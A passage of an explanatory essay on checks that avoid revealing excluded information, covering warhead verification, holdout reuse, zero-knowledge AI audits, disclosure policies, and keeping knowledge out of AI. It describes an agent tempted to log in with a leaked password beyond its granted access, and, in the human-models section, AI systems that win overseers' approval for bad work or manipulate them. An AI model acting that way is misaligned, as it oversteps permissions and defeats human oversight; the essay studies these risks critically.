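where β is the probability that the test misses a mismatch. The host can do this well by presenting one reference item and n − 1 fakes, each with its own matching preload. The trick works if the reference happens to get the one preload made for it, which has a probability of 1/n. Otherwise there is a mismatch, and the host escapes only if the test misses it. For ten items and a β of 0.1, the bound is 0.19, and further rounds reduce it. A mismatch also leaves a pattern in the totals that can reveal something about the objects, so the method protects only an honest host's secrets. Philippe and colleagues count this as a deterrent to cheating.

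### The 2016 demonstration

Philippe and colleagues tested the method at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, using two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel in place of a warhead. They hid the cubes under an aluminium hood and recorded the neutrons with a row of seven detectors, from one angle and at one neutron energy. They tested one arrangement identical to the reference and four that differed from it. They repeated each test ten times and added up the counts, which gave an effective N_max of 1,191.

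The identical arrangement gave a flat reading, with deviations that chance alone would equal or exceed 47% of the time. The average squared deviation was 2,646, close to the 2,964 that the team had predicted from known sources of noise. Swapping the pattern from left to right, adding a steel cube or removing one each produced differences too large to be plausibly due to chance (p of 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ or less). The hardest change to detect was replacing one steel cube with an aluminium one. A genuine item would deviate that much 1.3% of the time, and the team suggests repeated testing or a stricter criterion for differences of this size.

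The noise was not yet ideal because the host's picture of the reference item contains random errors, which enter every preload. Inspectors who measured many genuine items could learn something from these errors, though the host can make them as small as necessary by taking more pictures beforehand. The experiment confirmed that the physics works for simple objects, but it did not involve nuclear material. The team says that higher counts, other neutron energies and tests with nuclear material are still needed.

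### The need for a trusted reference

A flat reading shows only that an item matches the reference. If the reference is a dummy, every identical dummy will pass. Inspectors could avoid using a reference by testing for agreed attributes, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, but Glaser and colleagues point out that the host would then know exactly how much material could be removed without detection.

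The inspector therefore needs at least one warhead that she has good reason to believe is real. Philippe and colleagues suggest taking it from an active missile of her choice, since a country is unlikely to arm its missiles with dummies. An article from Princeton University describes a variant in which inspectors measure a large set of warheads, including some they picked from deployed missiles. At least some of those should be real, so if all the warheads in the set are identical, they are all real. Somebody then has to make sure that nobody swaps the reference warhead between inspections, which reviewers at Sandia National Laboratories (2015) considered a significant additional constraint.

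The method also depends on what the inspector can observe. Philippe and colleagues assume that she sees only the bubble counts and can't, for example, measure how radioactive the detectors have become. The two sides must agree in advance on how large a difference matters, because genuine warheads of the same type may vary slightly. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017), which simulates a related method using slower neutrons, leaves the effect of such variation on secrecy and accuracy to further research.

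*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) proposes that countries keep encrypted records of their warheads and prove, without revealing the details, that the records comply with a treaty. The proof covers only the records, so a country could still list a warhead that doesn't exist or omit a real one.

### Repeated checks against reserved data

Unlike an inspector, who asks the same question about every item, a data analyst usually asks many different questions and chooses later ones based on earlier answers. To find out whether a pattern is real, she typically splits her data into a training set, where she looks for patterns, and a holdout set, where she tests them. Here the excluded matter is the holdout set's accidental features. An honest analyst doesn't want to learn them, but each time she adjusts her work after a test, she fits it a little more closely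 to them. The holdout set then no longer works as an independent test.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) offers a solution called the reusable holdout. The analyst has full access to the training set but can consult the holdout set only through an algorithm, Thresholdout. With each question, the analyst requests the average of a score between 0 and 1, such as the share of records that a classifier labels correctly. The algorithm starts with the two data sets, a threshold T, a noise level σ and a budget B. It draws random numbers from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical around 0 and has a scale that sets how widely the numbers spread.

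1. Draw a random number γ with scale 2σ, and set the working threshold to T + γ.
2. When a question arrives, look at the budget. If B is less than 1, refuse to answer.
3. Otherwise, draw a random number η with scale 4σ, and calculate the average score on the training set and on the holdout set.
4. If the two averages differ by no more than the working threshold plus η, report the training average.
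5. If they differ by more, report the holdout average plus a random number ξ with scale σ. Then reduce B by 1, draw a new γ and reset the working threshold to T + γ.

Suppose T is 0.04 and the random numbers are small. A classifier is right on 63% of the training set and 62% of the holdout set. Thresholdout reports 63%, which the analyst already knew, so she learns only that the holdout figure is close to it. If the classifier had been right on only 50% of the holdout set, Thresholdout would have reported a figure close to 50% and reduced the budget by one. Without the random numbers γ and η, she could work out the holdout average precisely by varying a question slightly until the reply changed.

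The proof that this works relies on the replies being differentially private, meaning that each depends very little on any one record. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the number of times the analyst overfits grows more slowly than the square of that size. But even with a budget of 1, the theorem's formula requires about 1.7 million reserved records to answer 1,000 questions with at most a 5% chance that any answer is off by more than 0.1. Dwork and colleagues say that the values in the proof are not meant for direct use, and they chose less demanding ones for their experiment.

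The experiment used a training set and a holdout set of 10,000 records each. Every record had 10,000 random attributes and a label decided by a coin toss, so no classifier could predict the labels correctly more than 50% of the time. The simulated analyst worked the way many real analysts do.

1. She measured how strongly each attribute correlated with the label in the training set.
2. She checked each correlation on the holdout set, and kept the attribute only if both correlations had the same sign and exceeded one standard deviation.
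3. She took up to 500 of the strongest remaining attributes and let them vote on the label.
4. She tested the resulting classifier on the holdout set.

With 500 attributes, the reported accuracy was over 63% on both sets, although the true figure was 50%. About 5% of random attributes, or 500 out of 10,000, pass the check in step 2 by chance. Each has a small accidental correlation with the holdout labels, and together these correlations inflate the classifier's measured accuracy when the analyst tests it on the same records again.

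When the analyst had to use Thresholdout, with T set to 0.04, the reported accuracy was a valid estimate to within 0.04. In a second experiment, where 20 of the attributes were related to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier. These experiments were simulations with artificial data, and they used a different type of noise from the one in the proof.

Dwork and colleagues also prove a simpler result that shows why short answers are safer. If an analyst's next question depends on k bits of earlier answers, there are at most 2^k questions she could ask next. Suppose the holdout set gives a misleading answer to any question fixed in advance with probability at most β. Then it gives a misleading answer to the question she actually asks with probability at most 2^k × β. After ten yes-or-no answers, a risk of one in a million becomes at most about one in a thousand.

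### Auditing an AI model without seeing it

Researchers have also applied zero-knowledge proofs to audits of AI systems. In *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues (2025) describe a conflict between the legal requirement that AI systems be open to audit and their owners' need to protect confidential data and models. The team built a framework for producing zero-knowledge proofs while a system is being developed and operated, and found it best suited to audits on demand.

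The developer first publishes a commitment, a short string computed from the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). The string doesn't reveal the weights, but the developer can't substitute different ones without being caught. The auditor then supplies test inputs, and the developer returns a score with a proof that the committed model achieved it. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes the statement as public and the model as the private evidence that makes it true.

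*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs by what they certify. Some certify that a particular output came from the model a company committed to, so the company can't pass an audit with one model and serve customers another. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a service that sends the user such a proof with each answer. Other proofs certify every step of training, or a single property of it, such as that it followed a differentially private procedure.

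These proofs require a lot of computation. Certifying a property of the finished model takes less than certifying its training, because the amount of computation doesn't depend on the number of training steps. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that proofs of this kind took 41 to 59 seconds to produce for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The auditor could check a proof in under half a second. These times cover only the operations included in the paper's benchmarks, for passages of 512 tokens (words or parts of words), and a full audit would involve many passages.

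*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) still considers such proofs impractical for models with tens of billions of weights. It favours running the audit inside a protected part of a processor, which signs a statement identifying the model it ran and the conditions it ran under. Everyone then has to trust the hardware instead of the auditor's staff or computers.

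A valid proof may not establish what the auditor wants to know. If the developer knew the test inputs before committing to a model, it could have trained the model on them, and the proof of a high score would still be valid. The order of these steps therefore matters. In ZkAudit, which *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes, the developer commits to the training data and the weights before auditors decide what to compute from them. An auditor could then check whether the training data contains a certain document, but a search for its exact wording would miss a paraphrase, and the proof would correctly confirm that the search had found nothing.

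### When the agent does not yet know what to ask

In all these cases, the form of the question is settled before the check begins, though the exact question can come late, as in ZkAudit, or depend on earlier answers, as with Thresholdout. The answer is also useful without any explanation. An inspector needs to know only that an item failed. To find out why, she would need the pattern of counts, which can reveal part of the design.

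Answers to narrow questions add up, just as weak clues do. If an employee's salary is between 0 and 100,000, ten zero-knowledge proofs, each showing whether it is above or below a chosen figure, can narrow it to a range of about 100.

Suppose a programmer has to find out why a payroll program crashes, without learning what anyone earns. She can ask whether every salary is positive and whether the total matches the accounts. But the cause may be something she hasn't thought of, and people often discover such causes by looking through the records until something seems odd. An auditor searching an AI model for dangers that nobody has yet described has the same problem, because the developer has no exact statement to prove.

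The programmer can do much of her exploring on material that isn't excluded, just as Thresholdout leaves the analyst free to explore the training set. She can invent salaries and see whether the program crashes on them. If it crashes only on the real records, she can run it on half of them at a time without seeing them. With 1,024 employees and one faulty record, ten runs will identify the record without revealing the salary in it. She can then ask whether the entry contains a letter, a currency sign or a second decimal point. If none of her guesses is right, she or someone allowed to see the salary will have to look at the record.

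## Where a check must stop

The programmer looking for a fault in a payroll record may eventually have to read it, because she has run out of questions with harmless answers. Many checks have no such questions from the start. No zero-knowledge proof will establish that a stranger's website is secure, or that a letter has come to the wrong office. People who make such checks need rules about how far they may go.

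### Four marks of an impermissible check

An agent may not carry out a check that uses access it was not given. A hotel guest who finds a key card in the corridor may not try it on the doors to find out which room it opens, even if he does not intend to go in.

It may reveal more than the question needs, as when someone reads a whole diary to find out whose it is.

A check may change what is being checked. For example, a clerk who opens a sealed evidence bag to see whether anyone has tampered with the contents breaks the seal.

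Finally, a check may defeat the purpose of the task. An assessor in a blinded trial who wonders whether she is still blind might ask the trial office if her guess about a patient's treatment is right, but their answer would unblind her.

Any one of these marks is enough to rule out a check. The first applies regardless of consequences, so it rules out trying every door even if the guest would disturb no one. Permission can remove the first mark, but not the others. If the manager asks the guest to find the right door, the guest still may not go through the luggage behind it.

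### Testing somebody else's website

In a vulnerability disclosure policy, an organisation publicly states which of its computer systems outsiders may test for security flaws, what methods they may use, and where to report what they find. A directive from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2020) requires every federal agency to publish one, and CISA supplies a model text that agencies have adapted. A tester who follows CISA's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Template* and the similar *Vulnerability disclosure policy* of get.gov, the US government's site for registering .gov addresses, proceeds roughly as follows.

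1. She confirms that the system is on the list of those she may test.
2. She avoids the forbidden methods. These include flooding a system with traffic, tricking staff with fake emails and walking into the building.
3. If she finds a possible flaw, she exploits it only as far as necessary to confirm that it exists. She doesn't copy data out, set up lasting access for herself or use the flaw to reach other systems.
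4. She stops as soon as she has established the flaw or has come across any sensitive data, whichever happens first.
5. She notifies the organisation immediately, discloses the data to nobody else, and allows a reasonable time for repairs before she publishes anything about the flaw.

Suppose she has an account on a benefits website, and the web address of her own letter ends in 1041. She changes the number to 1042 and sees a stranger's letter. She has now established the flaw and encountered sensitive data, so she must stop. She will want to know whether 1043 works too and how many people the flaw affects, but the agency can find that out from its own code and records. If the site allows it, she could have opened two accounts and tried to read one's letter from the other, which would have demonstrated the same flaw without exposing anyone's data.

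The template also includes a request not to submit a high volume of low-quality reports, which gives testers a reason to confirm a suspicion before reporting it. The stopping rule limits how much confirming they may do. Following both is easy on the benefits website, because one letter is enough to prove the flaw. It is harder when a tester would have to intrude further to learn whether a flaw is trivial or exposes the whole database. Under these policies, she reports what she has and leaves the organisation to judge the severity.

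Policies also restrict the purpose of testing. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, offers sample clauses in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Templates for Reporters*. One clause permits testing to detect a vulnerability for the sole purpose of informing the organisation about it.

If no policy covers the system, the tester may be breaking the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. In May 2022 the Department of Justice directed prosecutors for the first time not to charge good-faith security research under that act. It defined such research as access solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, in a manner designed to avoid harm, by someone who uses the findings primarily to improve security. Because the definition depends on the tester's purpose and conduct, it can cover someone who had no permission. But the department's policy doesn't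 affect civil liability, according to an article on the legal news site JD Supra, so the owner of the system can still sue. Owners can offer testers firmer protection by publishing a policy that gives permission in advance.

### Letters and seized files

A lawyer's duties when she receives a misdirected letter depend on where she practises. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 4.4(b), a template for US state rules, requires her to notify the sender promptly if the document relates to her client's case and she knows or reasonably should know that it was sent by mistake.

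The model rule does not require the lawyer to stop reading. Under its official comments, other law determines whether she must return or delete the document, and returning it unread is a matter for her professional judgement. The association took a stricter view in a 1992 opinion, which it withdrew in 2005. One reason for leniency is that she also has a duty to her own client, whom the letter might help.

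California's version is closer to the security tester's rule. It applies when it is reasonably apparent that a document was sent by mistake and the lawyer knows or should know that it is privileged (legally protected as a confidential communication between lawyer and client). She may examine the document only as much as she needs to determine that it is privileged, and must then notify the sender. The greeting and a heading such as "advice on settlement" will often be enough. If a letter has no heading and only turns into legal advice on its second page, she will see more of the other side's confidential communication before she has to stop.

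Investigators who seize a suspect's computer may have thousands of documents to sort. They may not read any that are privileged, but they can't identify those without reading them. The usual solution in US federal cases is a filter team of prosecutors and agents who have no other part in the investigation. The team reads everything, holds back what is privileged and passes on the rest. Blinded trials also have one party screen what reaches another.

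In 2019 the Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit objected to a filter team. Federal agents investigating a lawyer at a Baltimore firm over his dealings with a single client had searched the firm and seized about 52,000 of his emails. Of these, 99.8% were neither to nor from that client and did not mention the client's surname. A magistrate judge had authorised the filter team, which could send documents it considered unprivileged straight to the investigators.

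The court held that deciding what is privileged is a judge's job, and that the magistrate judge had wrongly given it to the prosecuting side. She had also approved the arrangement before the search, after hearing only from the government, so the firm had no chance to object. A filter team can make mistakes or take a narrow view of privilege, and the investigators would then receive documents they should not see. The court was also concerned about the filter team reading the emails, because they contained the confidences of other clients, and the same US Attorney's office was investigating or prosecuting some of those clients.

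That last objection would stand even if the team never made a mistake. Clients are entitled to keep their confidences from the government, and a filter team is part of the government. A separate group of readers would be enough if the only aim were to keep privileged material from influencing one group of investigators. Because clients have this further right, the person who sorts the documents must be someone who is allowed to see the confidences. The Fourth Circuit wanted the magistrate judge to do it. In 2021 the Eleventh Circuit accepted a different arrangement, in which the people claiming privilege reviewed the seized documents first. They already know what the documents contain, so their review discloses nothing new, but they have an obvious incentive to claim too much, and a court may have to settle the disputes.

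### Tests that produce illegal material

Sometimes the law forbids the result of a test. A developer who wants to know whether an image model can produce sexual images of children could ask it for one, but if the safeguards fail, the test creates an illegal image. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that works to remove such images from the internet, pointed out in *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (November 2025) that testers in Britain would commit an offence even if they created one inadvertently. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that most companies have therefore relied on indirect and imperfect methods. As a result, according to the UK Government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), developers cannot identify when safeguards fail or verify that a repair has worked.

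On 12 November 2025, the UK government responded with a plan to authorise particular testers. Its *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* explains that ministers would be able to designate AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation. The bill then before Parliament already contained a power to permit tests of tools made to generate child abuse images. The amendment replaced that power with a wider one that also covers extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent.

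The bill became the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* on 29 April 2026, and sections 111 and 112, which contain the scheme, came into force on 29 June. They allow the Secretary of State to make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to a list of offences. Before a developer can rely on the defence, ministers must draft the regulations, consulting the Scottish and Northern Irish authorities on devolved matters, and both Houses of Parliament must approve them. The Secretary of State must then authorise that developer. Until then, a direct test carries the same legal risk as before.

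The same Act creates a new offence of making, possessing or supplying an image generator of this kind, with a maximum sentence of five years. According to the official text of late August 2026, it was not yet in force. But making or possessing the images themselves was already illegal, and that is the offence an ordinary tester risks committing.

Authorisation removes only the first mark. Somebody still has to decide how many images a tester may generate, who may look at them and what happens to them afterwards. The Act leaves these decisions to ministers, who can attach conditions to an authorisation and vary them later. Ministers can also suspend or withdraw the authorisation, and the regulations may make breaching a condition a crime punishable by a fine. The memorandum mentions the risk of an authorised tester substantially failing to comply.

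Under another measure in the Act, border officers who reasonably suspect a traveller can require him to unlock his phone, and can then scan it for files that match a police database of known abuse images. The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026) says that a scan takes about 15 seconds and alerts the officer to a match without displaying the image. The scan misses any illegal image not already in the database, so matching would be little use for testing an image generator, whose output is new. A person or a classifier has to judge what each generated image shows.

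The Internet Watch Foundation welcomed the scheme, but its *AI-generated child sexual abuse* calls for assessment to be mandatory, not just permitted, before a model goes on sale. Under the present scheme, a developer that would rather not know what its model can do never has to apply for authorisation.

### A password in a log

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to review the code of a web application. Someone saved a log among the files by mistake, and one line contains the address of a customer database, a user name and a password. The agent acquired the password properly, since its task was to read the files. It now wants to know whether the password works, so that it can say how serious the problem is.

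| Possible check | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the nearby lines to see whether the password is a dummy, such as "changeme" | Allowed | The log is among the files under review |
| Search the code for the setting that holds the password | Allowed | The agent has this access, and searching for the setting's name avoids copying the password |
| Ask the owner of the database whether the password is valid | Allowed | The owner has access and need only answer yes or no |
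| Log in to the database | Forbidden | It has all four marks |
| Try the password on the company's other systems | Forbidden | Nobody gave the agent access to them |
| Paste it into a public website that looks up leaked passwords | Forbidden | It could give the password to outsiders, which the review is meant to prevent |

The company gave the agent access to the code, and being able to log in to the database doesn't mean the agent has permission to. The password was issued to somebody else for another purpose. Logging in is still tempting because it would take a second and seems to settle the question.

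A login also reveals too much. The question has a yes-or-no answer, but a successful login opens a connection to the customers' records. Even if the agent disconnects at once, many database programs display table names or a recent entry as soon as they connect.

Trying a leaked password also changes the evidence. The owner will want to know whether anybody has used the password and will look for unfamiliar logins, which will now include the agent's own. If the attempt fails, it may count towards a limit that locks the account, which would stop the application that depends on it from working.

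The review is meant to make the application safer, and the result of the login would hardly affect what the agent should recommend. If the password works, the owner should change it and delete it from the log. If it fails, the owner should still change it, because the database may be refusing connections from the agent's network, or the same password may open something else.

Logging in could change one decision, whether to wake an engineer at three in the morning. A working password to a live customer database might justify that, but an expired one would not. This is the best argument for logging in, but it only shows that somebody should check quickly. The engineer is entitled to look up whether the password is current, and can do so without using it.

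The verdict would be different if the agent's instructions included testing the database with any credentials it finds. A single login might then be the agreed way to confirm the flaw. Under an ordinary disclosure policy, though, the exposed password is itself the flaw. The agent confirmed it by reading the line, and has also encountered sensitive data, so it must stop there. Its report should give the file and line number but not the password, which would otherwise end up in a second document.

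### One check, then a person

In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) propose a procedure called informed abstention. An agent that lacks something it needs for its next action pauses, names what is missing and tries to recover. If the user has left out a detail, the agent asks for it. If the agent can't confirm a fact, it makes one bounded check, then either continues or hands over to a person, explaining what it tried and what the person has to decide. If it lacks approval, it describes exactly what it is about to do and waits.

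They argue that the usual tests of AI agents discourage pausing. An agent that correctly guesses a missing record number gets full marks, while one that stops to ask may get none.

The researchers tested the procedure with a program that sits between the model and its tools and blocks any action whose conditions aren't met. They ran seven models through 144 simulated tasks in personnel and server administration. In 120, the agent should have stopped; in the other 24, the user had already supplied everything needed. With the program in place, the models blocked between 87.5% and 90.8% of the hazardous actions and completed between 75% and 91.7% of the safe tasks. Written instructions alone were less reliable. GPT-4o completed 19 of the 24 safe tasks with no instruction to be careful, but only one when told to avoid guessing and make sure that the user wanted to proceed.

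The contrast probably overstates what the program contributed. In the runs that used it, the prompt also included an instruction not to ask for confirmation again once the user had given it. That instruction alone could have prevented many failures on the safe tasks. The baseline prompt included an instruction not to delay, which would make any model look hasty. The experiment also did not involve knowledge that an agent must not acquire. The 24 hazardous tasks that called for a check concerned whether something had taken effect, such as a server restart.

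In the password case, the answer depends on what "bounded" means. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian say that the agent tries one clear check, which must not expand its "action space" or commit additional resources. Logging in to the database seems to break this rule, but that depends on whether "action space" means what the agent is able to do or what it is permitted to do. A coding agent with a command line is already able to connect to a database, so on the first reading a login expands nothing. The clause about resources doesn't settle the question, since every check uses some resources and a login uses very little.

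"One" is also ambiguous. In the experiment, the program reads the relevant record up to five times, half a second apart, before it gives up. Repeating the same question is reasonable when a server needs a moment to restart. But if the limit applies to questions rather than reads, an agent might count five different searches of a customer database as one check on whether a password works. The definition also doesn't limit what a check may reveal. Someone who looks in the payroll to see whether a bonus has gone through may see everyone's salary in a single query, using access she already has.

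In the experiment none of this caused trouble, because the developers had chosen the check. For a bonus payment, the program counts the entries in a ledger and checks whether the number has gone from two to three. It can't look at anything else. "Bounded" is therefore defined well enough for cases where a person has specified each tool's check beforehand, but not for instructing an agent that picks its own checks. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian acknowledge that writing these specifications becomes a burden once an organisation has hundreds of tools.

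A usable limit would have to specify which system the agent may query, what the reply may contain, how often the agent may ask, and whether asking changes anything. Many companies keep their passwords in a central store. For the code review, the rule could let the agent query the store once about whether the password for a named account is current, with the store returning only "yes", "no" or "unknown". If the reply is "unknown", the agent reports the file and line to the database's owner and continues the review.

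## Keeping knowledge out of an AI system

A rule can limit what an agent looks up, as in the code review, but developers can also try to build a system that lacks the excluded knowledge. Some alignment researchers think an AI system would be safer if it had little knowledge of how people think. Other researchers try to keep hazardous science out of language models, either by filtering it out of the training text or by removing it from a trained model.

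### Systems that do not model people

A human model is an AI system's internal representation of how people think, judge or behave. Many proposals for safe AI depend on one because the system has to learn what people want from what they say, do and approve of. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) gave reasons for caution about human models and asked researchers to put more effort into systems that work without them.

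Their main argument is about checking the system's work. Suppose developers want an advanced AI system to design the public transport for a new city. They aren't sure the system is safe, so they run it first on data about an invented city and then on stranger data. The designs look sensible and come with supporting arguments and statistics. How far the developers should trust these designs depends partly on whether the system models people.

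The developers can check only whether a design looks good to them. If the system knows about transport but not about the developers, a design probably looks good because it is good. If the system also knows what the developers notice and what persuades them, it can win approval for a bad design by making it convincing, and it may do so whenever that is easier than producing a good one.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose half of a system's designs are good, and the reviewers approve 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. The probability that an approved design is good is then

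0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.2) = 0.82

If the system has learned to make bad designs convincing, so that the reviewers approve 80% of those too, the probability that an approved design is good falls to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8) = 0.53. It was 0.5 before the review, so the developers learn almost nothing from approval. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to teaching to the test. When a student prepares by studying old exam papers, her score partly reflects her skill at passing exams rather than her knowledge of the subject.

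Leaving out human models does not completely solve the problem. If the developers adjust the system each time they notice a flawed design, they will tend to end up with a version whose flaws they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure toward hidden flaws to be weaker, because it acts only when somebody rejects a design, whereas a system that models its judges can fit every design to them.

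They also worry that a good psychological model would help a system manipulate its overseers by predicting which mistakes they will make, which loopholes they will overlook and how they will react to what it does. A system that models people accurately is similar in design to one that uses such a model to manipulate them, so a programming error might turn the first into the second. An error that reversed the system's objective would also be worse if that objective concerned human welfare than if it concerned abstract puzzles.

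Another concern is that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person might be able to suffer. Bostrom calls the mistreatment of such simulated minds "mind crime". A system might commit it just by working out in great detail how someone would respond to terrible news.

### The behaviourist genie

Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes one form such a system could take. A genie, in Bostrom's terminology, is an AI that carries out orders of limited scope. A behaviorist genie would understand material objects and technology very well, but would model minds only in as much detail as an approved class of models allows. The name refers to psychologists such as B. F. Skinner, who avoided talking about what goes on inside people's heads. Besides preventing manipulation and mind crime, the restriction could make it harder for the AI to improve itself, and could keep it from modelling distant superintelligences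 that might be hostile.

Arbital outlines two designs. In the first, the AI may modify itself and has to detect when a problem is becoming one about minds, so that it can switch to the approved models. In the second, the AI does not improve itself, and its programmers know all its algorithms and have chosen ones that give it little ability to model people.

The self-modifying design needs a test to certify that a computation is not a person. The test must never pass a computation that is a person, but it must pass enough harmless computations for the AI to do its work. The same trade-off applies to Pérez-Acle's gatekeeper. The AI would also have to recognise every attempt to model a human, including attempts to model things that humans partly affect, such as a household's electricity use. Avoiding models of alien civilisations would be simpler, because no visible aliens affect the other things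 the AI has to predict.

In the fixed design, human monitors could approve each new subject before the AI models it. But if the AI opened a new subject every second, the monitors would have to approve 86,400 a day.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano commented on the entry that developers were very unlikely to accept such a large loss of effectiveness for safety. He also doubted that the restriction would make the problem much easier. He argued that a system that is safe only until it starts thinking about people has a deep flaw that will probably cause trouble in some other way.

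Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed, in the comments on Arbital's page about task-directed AI, over whether an obedient AI needs a detailed model of humans. Christiano did not think an AI could carry out instructions well unless it could predict its user about equally well, since an order to do no harm depends on what the user would count as harm. Yudkowsky replied that a cautious AI could make a burrito without predicting what people would think of the long-term effects of AI burrito-making on society. It could avoid all unnecessary effects, including harmless ones, and report any large effects it expected so that the user could check them. He expected this to be difficult, but plausibly much easier than predicting what people would consider harmful. This approach works only if the AI can tell which effects are unnecessary without knowing much about what people care about.

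### Objections to leaving people out

Kumar and Garrabrant themselves list several difficulties. It isn't obvious how to put such a system to good use. An AI excellent at proving theorems doesn't by itself improve anyone's life, so somebody has to turn useful tasks into exact problems that don't mention people. Exact statements of a task usually leave out things people care about, and nobody knows how to fill these gaps automatically without a human model. On some tasks, modelling people may produce the best results.

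Tasks also carry information about the people who set them. It is hard to specify a transport problem without describing the passengers. Puzzles also reveal something about their designers.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, considers the loss of usefulness the main obstacle to avoiding human models. An AI system could behave in a vast number of ways, and people want only a few of them. Picking out one behaviour in a million takes about 20 bits of information about what people want. The most useful systems will therefore be those with the most such information, so they will understand people well. Avoiding human models would mean forgoing these systems, which Shah thinks is feasible only with very strong global coordination or if a single developer is far ahead of everyone else.

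In a 2021 conversation with Garrabrant, Shah also argued that leaving out human models would mean giving up much of human oversight. A physics system that receives feedback only on its results need not learn much about people, because the feedback can depend on whether its predictions match measurements. But if people also judge its reasoning, their feedback contains information about how they think. Shah guessed that this would increase the information about people in a physics system tenfold, though he said he had made the number up. For a sales or marketing system, he guessed, it might add 1%, because the task is already about people. Without such feedback, a system might reach correct answers by reasoning that nobody had checked or could follow.

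By then Garrabrant had a different main reason for leaving out human models. He thought that inspecting a system's internal workings might eventually show whether it was thinking about physics or about people. He had much less hope that inspection could distinguish legitimate thinking about people from planning to manipulate them. An overseer would therefore have some chance of detecting a breach if all human modelling were banned. Shah agreed that oversight becomes harder as a task gets closer to manipulation, but he was more optimistic about oversight in general.

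Shah thought that a science-only system might be the less risky choice if it was somewhat more intelligent than people. He was much more afraid of a vastly more intelligent one. If it had goals of its own, it might seek more resources, which would give it a reason to learn about the people who control those resources, and it could learn quickly. Both men thought the approach would probably fail, but Garrabrant considered it neglected and was also pessimistic about the alternatives. Shah preferred to improve oversight while steering AI towards fields such as physics and engineering.

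Leading general-purpose systems have since developed in the opposite direction. They learn by predicting enormous amounts of text, most of it written by people, and to do this they have to represent a good deal about people. Kumar and Garrabrant had named human text and video as training data likely to produce human models, and suggested using computer-generated virtual environments instead. They also thought developers should decide early whether a design will use human models. The choice of data has already settled this for today's language models. Avoiding human models is still practical for specialised systems, such as programs that learn Go by playing against themselves or AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

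Developers can't keep an AI system from learning about people by deleting text about them, because nearly everything people write is evidence about them. Removing knowledge by training is more promising for subjects that only a small share of documents discuss.

### Filtering the training data

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, a stage called pretraining. Filtering removes text about the excluded subject before this stage. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for specialised biology that might help someone cause serious harm.

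1. They took 24,453 documents on the subject and had a language model extract a list of typical terms.
2. A program searched every training document for these terms. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained too few of them to need further attention.
3. In the strictest version, the team discarded all the other documents. In a milder version, used only for the last stage of training, a small classifier scored each one, and the team discarded those that scored above a threshold.
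4. They trained new models from scratch on what was left.

The models trained on filtered text and a comparison model trained on unfiltered text each had 6.9 billion weights and learned from 550 billion tokens. The strict filter removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of those in the last stage. The milder filter removed 5.0% of the last-stage documents. Even with the classifier, filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

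The team tested the models' knowledge with questions about related but harmless biology. The standard multiple-choice test measured knowledge poorly, because always picking the longest of the four answers would score 46%. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. In a separate test of 1,076 questions, the model had to rate each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on this test, and the team found no loss of unrelated abilities.

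The team also had a language model rewrite the documents to include false information, then mixed the results into the last stage of training. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology questions. The team suspects that the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit hints in the questions.

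Filtering does not work for everything developers may want to exclude. Other researchers had found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into producing it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering can keep a model from acquiring precise knowledge, which comes from a few documents, but cannot prevent general tendencies, which a model can show without such knowledge.

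### Making a trained model forget

Unlearning starts from a model that already has the knowledge. *QUAIL* (2026) describes the simplest method, gradient ascent.

1. Divide the data into a forget set, whose influence the model should lose, and a retain set, whose knowledge it should keep.
2. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to make the training text more probable. For the forget set, do the reverse, so that the text becomes less probable.
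3. Check that the model has lost what was in the forget set and still does well on the retain set.

Other methods alter how the model processes text internally. One common method, RMU, pushes the model's internal representation of text from the forget set towards a random pattern, while preserving its representation of other text. Another, circuit breaking, trains the model to process harmful text as differently as possible from how it originally did.

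Developers often define successful unlearning by what the model outputs. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025), for instance, defines a fact as unlearned if the probability that the model reveals it is below a small limit, whatever the question. A model that still has the knowledge could meet this definition by not disclosing it.

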